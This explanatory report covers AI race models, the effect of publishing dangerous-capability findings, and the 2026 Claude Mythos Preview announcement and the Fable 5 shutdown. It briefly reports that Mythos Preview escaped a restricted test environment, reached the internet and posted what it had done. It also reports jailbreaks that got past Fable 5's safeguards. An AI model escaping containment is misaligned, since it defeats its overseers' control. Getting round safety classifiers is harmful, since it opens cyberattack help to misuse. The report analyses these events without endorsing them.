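Most of these results are for two competitors, but the AI race has more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams always add danger when capabilities are public. With µ at 3 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 16 to 33 percent when capabilities are public and from 8 to 17 percent when they are secret. For much larger values of µ, extra teams make a secret race safer, because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

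Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs that choose how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan assumed that three racing labs use half their computing power this way and get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The model gives about 28 months and a 53 percent chance with two labs, and under 15 months and 81 percent with four or five.

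The starting figures come from a scenario, so only the direction of the change is informative, and even that depends partly on how risk is counted. Gan's main version keeps the industry's total hazard the same at a given speed, so each lab feels responsible for a smaller share of it as others join. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down as more join, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

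The models also make strong assumptions about how safety affects speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, some precautions, such as better security around an AI system, may barely slow development, and some safety research makes a product more useful. If precautions slow development only a little, rivals gain less by dropping them, and publicity is less dangerous than the model implies.

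Gan fixed safety research at 5 percent of computing power, then examined what happens when that research becomes 25 percent more productive. If labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs speed up because each extra month of work now feels safer, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. A public warning that prompts more safety research might therefore reduce the danger by less than the research alone would suggest.

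Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both sides invest less in safety when the loser's technology can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each then depends partly on the other's precautions.

Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly if every lab published all its capability research at once. No lab could then get ahead, and each would fully share the danger that its work added to. The labs would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

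Publishing an evaluation is very different from publishing research. Rivals who read that a model can break into computer networks learn that its developer has a lead, but they don't get the research they need to catch up. They keep racing for the prize, knowing more about who is winning. Gan also notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign competitors, whom Gan's model leaves out. Publishing everything about a dangerous capability would also help people misuse it.

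### Watching a rival in order to slow down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which gives them a way to enforce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

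If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can instead advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. A firm may hold back because it expects its rival to start racing as soon as it does so itself.

Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of a firm's top speed, and both firms have agreed to keep pace with it. One firm secretly develops at full speed for six months before its rival can tell:

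hidden lead = 6 months × (1 − 0.5) = 3 months of full-speed development

The rival can then race too, but it cannot win back the lead. The longer progress stays hidden, the more tempting it is to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could make restraint easier to sustain by reporting on models before their release.

In the newer model, publicity helps when two rivals are level, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that respect it seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release AI systems repeatedly and can change their plans between releases. But this restraint requires continuing, reliable information about both firms. A single announcement by one developer supplies much less, and its rival may learn only that it has fallen behind.

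### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer that warns of danger may benefit if its competitors slow down, so a leading AI company that calls for caution can look as if it is protecting its lead. Auditors rarely face this suspicion, because they gain nothing when a client's lenders become alarmed and may well lose the client.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

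The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its existing state after the conditions that justified it have changed. In the model, labs keep racing because a lab that stops for a safety project may lose its position. They therefore require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together.

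Selective disclosure makes matters worse. If a lab shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival may stop trusting any of it.

An invented example shows how much trust matters. A lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. Its rival would warn of a real danger 90 percent of the time, and would give a false warning 10 percent of the time if there were none. After a warning, the lab should put the chance of danger at 69 percent:

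(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the lab suspects that its rival would exaggerate harmless results 60 percent of the time, the same warning raises the lab's estimate only to 27 percent. If the lab then runs its own test, which is four times as likely to come out positive when the danger is real as when it is not, a positive result raises the estimate to 60 percent.

The ICML paper finds that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. One likely reason is that a lab has less to gain from exaggerating if others will soon catch it. But a rival that can almost verify the danger has probably almost built the dangerous capability, so the most credible warning may come late. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could confirm the danger sooner, provided that both labs trust it.

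### A danger or a lead

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone think advanced AI is more dangerous. If the winner still takes nearly everything, the pressure to deploy first hardly changes. The warning can speed up the race if each side thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, because the warning then makes each side fear a rival's victory more. The paper concludes that a warning shot helps only if it changes what the players stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

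Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more hopeful result, since a high enough risk makes racing unprofitable. The models differ largely in what second place is worth. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that falls behind keeps earning profits as long as there is no disaster, so both firms have profits to protect. A firm that expects to lose everything by coming second has much less reason to slow down.

These models also assume that a disaster would hurt the developers themselves. This assumption fits an AI that escapes human control better than it fits many of the dangers evaluators test for. If criminals use an AI to attack hospitals, its developer may face lawsuits and regulation, but rival developers may lose nothing. To those rivals, a finding that the AI is good at cyberattacks is mainly evidence that its developer has built an AI that programs well.

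Rivals can read the same report as news of a danger or of a lead, and none of the race models includes both. In Armstrong and Emery-Xu's work, publicity reveals only how capable each side is. In the ICML model, labs share evidence of risk. A dangerous capability evaluation reveals both, and its effect on rivals probably depends on which of the two surprises them. Competitors who already knew roughly how capable the AI system was would learn mostly about the danger.

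### The case for publishing anyway

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, argued for publishing test tasks, results and detailed accounts of what AI agents could and couldn't do. He wrote at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR. He accepted that publication might attract investment and speed up AI, but guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as that downside.

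Christiano argued mainly that underestimating AI is dangerous, because developers who do so will protect their models poorly against theft or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He also argued that outsiders learn more from publication than competitors do. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, and they were working about as fast as money, chips and trained staff allowed. If so, the race models overstate the harm of publicity, because in them rivals learn something important from it. This argument is more convincing for a language model already on sale than for one that only its developer has used.

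His other argument was about timing. Extra investment now uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise make later. For work on AI agents, Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day would slow it by half a day in future, and that a day later on, when AI is more powerful and more people are working on its risks, is worth about two days now:

days lost now = 1

value of days gained later = 0.5 × 2 = 1

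On those figures, the later slowdown fully offsets the acceleration. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable for that slowdown. At 0 nothing offsets the acceleration, and at 0.9 the trade is clearly good, so this part of the case depends on a number that nobody knows well.

Christiano also claimed that better agents would themselves be good for safety, which drew the sharpest objection. He expected agents to work through steps that people could read and check. A critic replied that developers would instead train agents on whole tasks and reward them for results, which would make their reasoning harder to inspect. Developers now rely heavily on such training, so the critic was at least partly right. Others noted that the case for publishing test results doesn't depend on Christiano's claim, and he agreed.

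Another critic distinguished testing what people are about to build anyway from building a better agent than anyone would otherwise have tried to build. Publishing results from the first kind of work reveals little that the world wouldn't soon discover, but the second kind could create the capability it was meant to measure. Evaluators may find it hard to know in advance which kind they are doing.

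Another worry was that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities, treating it as proof that they had the best model. One commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models tested, without saying which model achieved it. The evaluation team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. The public can then see how far AI has advanced without any company getting a ranking to advertise, but this works only when an evaluator tests several developers' models together.

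Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI escaping human control, and did not consider how a detailed report might help criminals. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including theirs. That advice applies at least as much to Christiano's ratio of five or ten to one, which he called a wild guess.

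## The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Investors, governments, software companies and rival developers all reacted within weeks. The rivals had already begun much of what they did. The announcement probably did more for defenders, although its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the free access Anthropic gave them.

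### The leak and the announcement

The public first heard of the model by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft blog post about the model. The company's web-publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting.

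In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that similar models would soon outpace defenders. It already planned to give the model first to organisations that could use it to make their own software safer, so the leak did not cause that decision. After Nolan contacted the company, it closed off the files, blamed "human error" and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

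The official announcement came twelve days later and contained much more evidence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic described only flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the same text in April. The hashes let Anthropic make checkable claims without helping attackers in the meantime.

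Project Glasswing gave defenders access to the model. It started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text about the length of a word) that they feed into the model and $125 per million that it produces. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

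The company published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

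### Share prices

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell after the leak and again after the announcement. On March 27, Sharecast News (2026) reported that they had fallen because of the leaked drafts. Inshorts' *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* put the drop at 4.5 percent for a cybersecurity stock fund and about 6 percent each for CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

On April 9, two days after the announcement, Zscaler's shares fell another 11.4 percent and CrowdStrike's fell 7.5 percent, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The wider market rose that day. CrowdStrike's early access to the model as a Glasswing partner did not reassure its shareholders.

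Investors were apparently more worried about competition than about hackers. Digital Today attributed the March declines to concern that AI companies' tools would reduce demand for existing security products. The second fall suggests that investors learned something new from the announcement, though analysts were also divided over Zscaler's prospects at the time.

When an auditor doubts a company's survival, that company suffers most of the commercial harm. After the Mythos Preview announcement, the harm fell on other companies, while Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares, gained a reputation for having the strongest model. The drop in share prices would affect the danger itself only if it forced security firms to cut back their work, and two days of losses are poor evidence of that.

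### What defenders found

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts vulnerabilities rated "high" or "critical" at 21 organisations that took part in Glasswing. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The final figures will probably be higher, because companies often record a flaw publicly some time after finding it. These flaws already existed, so finding more of them was mostly good news.

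The credits make it hard to say how much of the rise was due to a better model. Suppose a company used to run 100 AI searches of its code each month and found one serious flaw in every ten searches. With free credits, it runs 242:

flaws found before = 100 × 0.1 = 10

flaws found with credits = 242 × 0.1 = 24.2

That is a rise of 142 percent, even though each search is no better than before. Epoch AI doesn't know how many searches the 21 organisations ran, and OpenAI was also paying for defensive work.

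Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

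Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of one kind of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both advantages are useful because people have to check every report before anyone fixes the flaw.

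The credits are less of a problem for judging whether the warning helped, because Anthropic gave them out as part of its response to the danger, though it could have done so without publicity. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so some of April's rise probably came from work that began before the announcement. A fairer test of publicity would be to look at software companies that read the announcement but had no access to the model. If they also began to find and fix more flaws, some of that improvement would be due to the announcement.

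Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone fixes it. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that his industry had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities and already had many that it didn't fix. When Anthropic announced the model, over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That figure was bound to be high because Anthropic had found the flaws only in the preceding weeks, but Lindner's point still applies to organisations with few security staff.

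After a software maker publishes a fix, users still have to install it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that this often takes weeks or months, and that schools, hospitals and utilities may run old systems for which no fix exists. A study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that a freely downloadable model could exploit flaws in Firefox after developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Publishing a fix can therefore also give attackers information, and the benefit of an early warning depends on how fast the last users update.

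### Governments and banks

According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the announcement, including staff at the government's cybersecurity agency and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new models. The company was on bad terms with the government at the time. The Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

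Just Security reports that several agencies worked around that ban to test Mythos Preview for defensive use. CAISI announced agreements to test three more developers' models before release, and the White House was reportedly considering an order on vetting new models. By June, government testing with Mythos had uncovered vulnerabilities in secret American systems, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

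Officials also held emergency meetings with banks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so the others at first had to prepare without the model. Unlike an auditor's doubts about a particular bank, the announcement gave depositors no reason to think one bank was weaker than the rest, so officials could discuss it openly with much less risk of starting a run.

The American government also tried to control who else got access. It reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing. European allies complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026). In June the government imposed export controls on the models that followed.

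Private briefings alone might have produced some of these reactions, particularly the testing by American agencies. But Anthropic could not have expected the news to stay secret if it had briefed every bank, ally and hospital. The announcement probably made the most difference to people the company would not have briefed.

### OpenAI

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests for security work. It also opened its programme for vetted defenders to thousands of people. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described this as in effect a direct response to Glasswing.

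OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on February 5, two months before Anthropic's announcement, along with $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI already expected many models with strong cyber abilities to become widely available soon. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published with the April release, listed earlier work, including a security tool that had entered private testing six months before. OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to prepare for its own stronger models.

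The dates mostly support OpenAI's account of a long-standing plan, though a company has good reason to describe its reaction to a rival that way. Anthropic's announcement is very unlikely to have started the programme, but it may have affected when OpenAI opened up access and how it presented the decision, because adapting an existing model can be quick.

OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.5, about sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates the release to two weeks before May 7. Sixteen days is far too short to plan and train a leading model, so OpenAI must have built most of GPT-5.5 before it could have read Anthropic's results.

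GPT-5.5 also performed better than reports of Anthropic's lead had suggested. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein had cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute had tested.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how quickly all developers were advancing. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. OpenAI did not need a public warning to know that this kind of work was possible, and it was already racing. The models of AI races suggest that publicity is most dangerous between close rivals, as Anthropic and OpenAI were, but the dates make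 it unlikely that the announcement sped up OpenAI's work that spring. It could have affected later models, but there is little evidence on that.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies had more reason to worry, because Anthropic had shut them out of Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an analysis by the consulting firm IDC, whose analysts in China pointed out that banks, hospitals and power companies there use much of the software in which the model had found flaws. Glasswing partners could use the model to find and fix these flaws, but Chinese companies would have to search for them on their own.

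Just Security expected this exclusion to raise the stakes for Chinese developers trying to catch up, but also to give China more reason to negotiate with the United States over AI security.

China's leading developers release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The developers can't withdraw these models or monitor how people use them, and users can often remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test in which one of these models, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

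Open-weight models were catching up with closed ones before the announcement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models used in the estimate, came out around April, so DeepSeek must have done most of the work on it before the announcement.

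In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so their figures cannot show whether the gap widened over the summer. The figures also do not establish whether the warning made Chinese developers speed up.

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model's release may have slowed imitation. Competitors learned from the announcement what the model could do, but without access to its answers they could not use the easiest way of copying it, distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. A writer for the Chinese outlet Founder Park, also translated in ChinaTalk, argued that rivals would struggle even to learn how unreleased models worked.

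### Unauthorised access

Just Security reported that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. The group therefore exploited the company's arrangements for running and sharing the model rather than any technical detail in the announcement, but the publicity may have given it a reason to try. Platformer similarly argued that stealing the model itself had become much more tempting once its capabilities were public.

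The March leak had already revealed the model's existence, though, and on March 31 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, rather than for the model. These accidents suggest that the company could not have relied on keeping the model's existence secret for long, even if it had preferred to.

### What would have happened without the announcement

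After March 26, Anthropic could no longer stay completely silent, because Fortune had published the main claims and Anthropic had confirmed the model existed. The realistic alternative to the announcement was a quieter Glasswing, in which Anthropic would have given the same partners the same credits but said little in public. Those partners would probably have found most of the same flaws.

Other developers would have reached the same level fairly soon. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single score and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend:

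April 2026 + 7 months = November 2026

On this estimate, a typical leading developer would have had such a model by November 2026 if Anthropic had never built one. The 90 percent interval is 3 to 13 months, or July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months. The two models are therefore around four months of progress apart, although the intervals overlap and the gap could be much smaller.

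Open-weight models usually lag by six to seven months, so counting from April 7, they would catch up with Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made a similar guess in April, telling Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding flaws. These dates may be too early because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, and AISI warned in July that its estimate could not show whether open-weight developers would soon repeat it.

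The announcement came perhaps half a year before defenders would have faced the same abilities in models that nobody controls. That was enough time to fix many flaws but not to replace old systems in hospitals and power plants. GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks, which shortened the period when only Anthropic had such a model, though OpenAI also built safeguards into its models and kept the most permissive versions for vetted users.

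The announcement probably made a major AI-assisted attack less likely, which would make it a self-defeating warning in the good sense, but nobody has calculated its effect on the risk. The clearest danger was that it would accelerate rivals, who were already moving fast for other reasons. It plausibly helped defenders outside Glasswing, though nobody has measured that benefit.

### Whether the warning was marketing

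Critics often accuse AI companies of describing their products as frightening to make them sound impressive. The leaked files that described the new model lent this charge some support, because they also contained plans for a retreat at an English manor where Anthropic would show unreleased Claude features to the heads of large European companies.

The Chinese commentator Cyber Zen Heart, translated in ChinaTalk, thought the restricted release reflected real concern about safety but also helped Anthropic set high prices. Anyone who wanted the strongest model had to join Glasswing and eventually pay for it. Founder Park's writer compared the arrangement to collecting protection money.

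Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. In the leaked drafts, quoted by The Decoder, the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. It might have limited access for a while even if the model had been harmless. The $100 million in credits may also have cost Anthropic less than that figure, because companies normally value credits at the price customers would pay. Companies often offer free use at first to win paying customers.

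On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that this came just over a week after the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering. A sceptic could fairly ask why Anthropic was selling a class of model in June that it had considered too dangerous for the public in April. Anthropic had said in April, however, that it eventually wanted to release such models widely, once it had better safeguards, and it gave the more permissive Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The timing is consistent with both a commercial motive and the plan Anthropic had described in April.

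Outsiders confirmed much of what Anthropic had said, which is the best reply to the charge. AISI, which does not sell the model, found a real improvement in its own tests. Stamos called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". Praise from the partners is weaker evidence because they had received free access. Platformer's columnist also disclosed a tie to Anthropic, where his fiancé worked.

Part of the dispute came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some people argued that it was no better than GPT-5.5, which was true on several tests because the testers had used an early version. Glasswing partners received a stronger version, which completed AISI's company-network simulation in six of ten attempts, twice as many as GPT-5.5, and was the first model to finish a second simulation. Some older tests had also become too easy to show a difference between the two models.

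Anthropic claimed that the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI concluded that it was clearly much better at exploiting them but not necessarily much better at finding them. On that evidence, the warning was mostly accurate, but Anthropic was too confident about the improvement in finding flaws.

An accurate warning can also be good advertising. Anthropic attributed the model's cyber abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which is what its customers pay for. A bank that reads that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in well-tested software learns that the model is dangerous and would probably be excellent at checking the bank's own code.

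A going-concern opinion, in which an auditor doubts that a company will survive, never brings that company better loan terms or more orders. Readers of audit reports therefore worry mainly that auditors understate problems, while readers of a developer's warning have to consider that the danger may be exaggerated.

Some alarming findings do not help to sell a model. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos Preview had escaped from a restricted test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of what it had done. This would have given companies good reason to hesitate before letting the model work on their own systems, though some readers may have found it impressive.

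## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In April, Anthropic warned the public about Claude Mythos Preview and decided for itself who could use the model. In June, Amazon reported a flaw to the US government, and a day later Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models for every customer. The public model, Fable 5, stayed off for nearly three weeks. The order led to a stronger safeguard, but the flaw was probably minor, and such a drastic response gives developers and testers reasons to keep quiet about the next one.

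### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that seem to ask for or provide help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

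Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak within days. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that other developers' leading models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

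A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A Commerce Department letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt an AI model already in wide public use.

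Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

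### The dispute over severity

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak". The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful help.

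On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is more serious than finding one. Its first statement had not mentioned this, although Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The omission may have been due to haste. Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

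David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

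These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic did not pull the models when officials first asked. It could have paused them within 90 minutes but could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in that time.

The deeper disagreement was about what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with what an attacker could get from other models and found no difference. Officials seem to have focused on the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. On that view, any hole in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, even if it has let through only minor things so far.

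That would be a good reason for alarm if the technique, or a small variation on it, could reach abilities that other models lack. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She doesn't work for Anthropic, but Anthropic showed her the report. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials.

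There was also some reason to doubt the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Fable 5's model card described a jailbreak by Britain's AISI, whose testers got past the safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer automated tasks. But Anthropic had said at the release that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build those.

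Amazon's report was probably not the only cause of the order. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

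The earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models may also have influenced the order. Sacks denied any connection, but CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner asking whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. If officials were already looking for a reason to act, the same report about a different developer might have led only to a few phone calls. The case therefore shows how much a finding can harm a developer that is on bad terms with its government, which may be far more than it would harm others.

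### Amazon's several interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, used Mythos as a Glasswing partner and developed its own AI models. It therefore had something to gain from both Anthropic's success and its failure.

The investment was probably the larger interest. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Amazon filing that recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, apparently on its Anthropic stake. With that much at stake, Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, so its concern was likely sincere, though that doesn't show it was justified. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, or whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

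Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, which gave it a reason to stay silent about the flaw, but it reported the flaw anyway. American rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, mainly because shares give them the same reason to hide bad news. The motives of the other companies that called officials are harder to judge because Axios did not name them. If one of them competed with Anthropic, it had an interest in making the flaw sound serious.

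### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and the new one blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

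The government's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable 5, but it weakens the case for having removed the model.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic listed four:

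- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, the government will get expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government.
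- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and they had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release date several times and had heard no objection. The second commitment probably matters most here, because officials would hear about the next serious jailbreak from Anthropic rather than from one of its investors.

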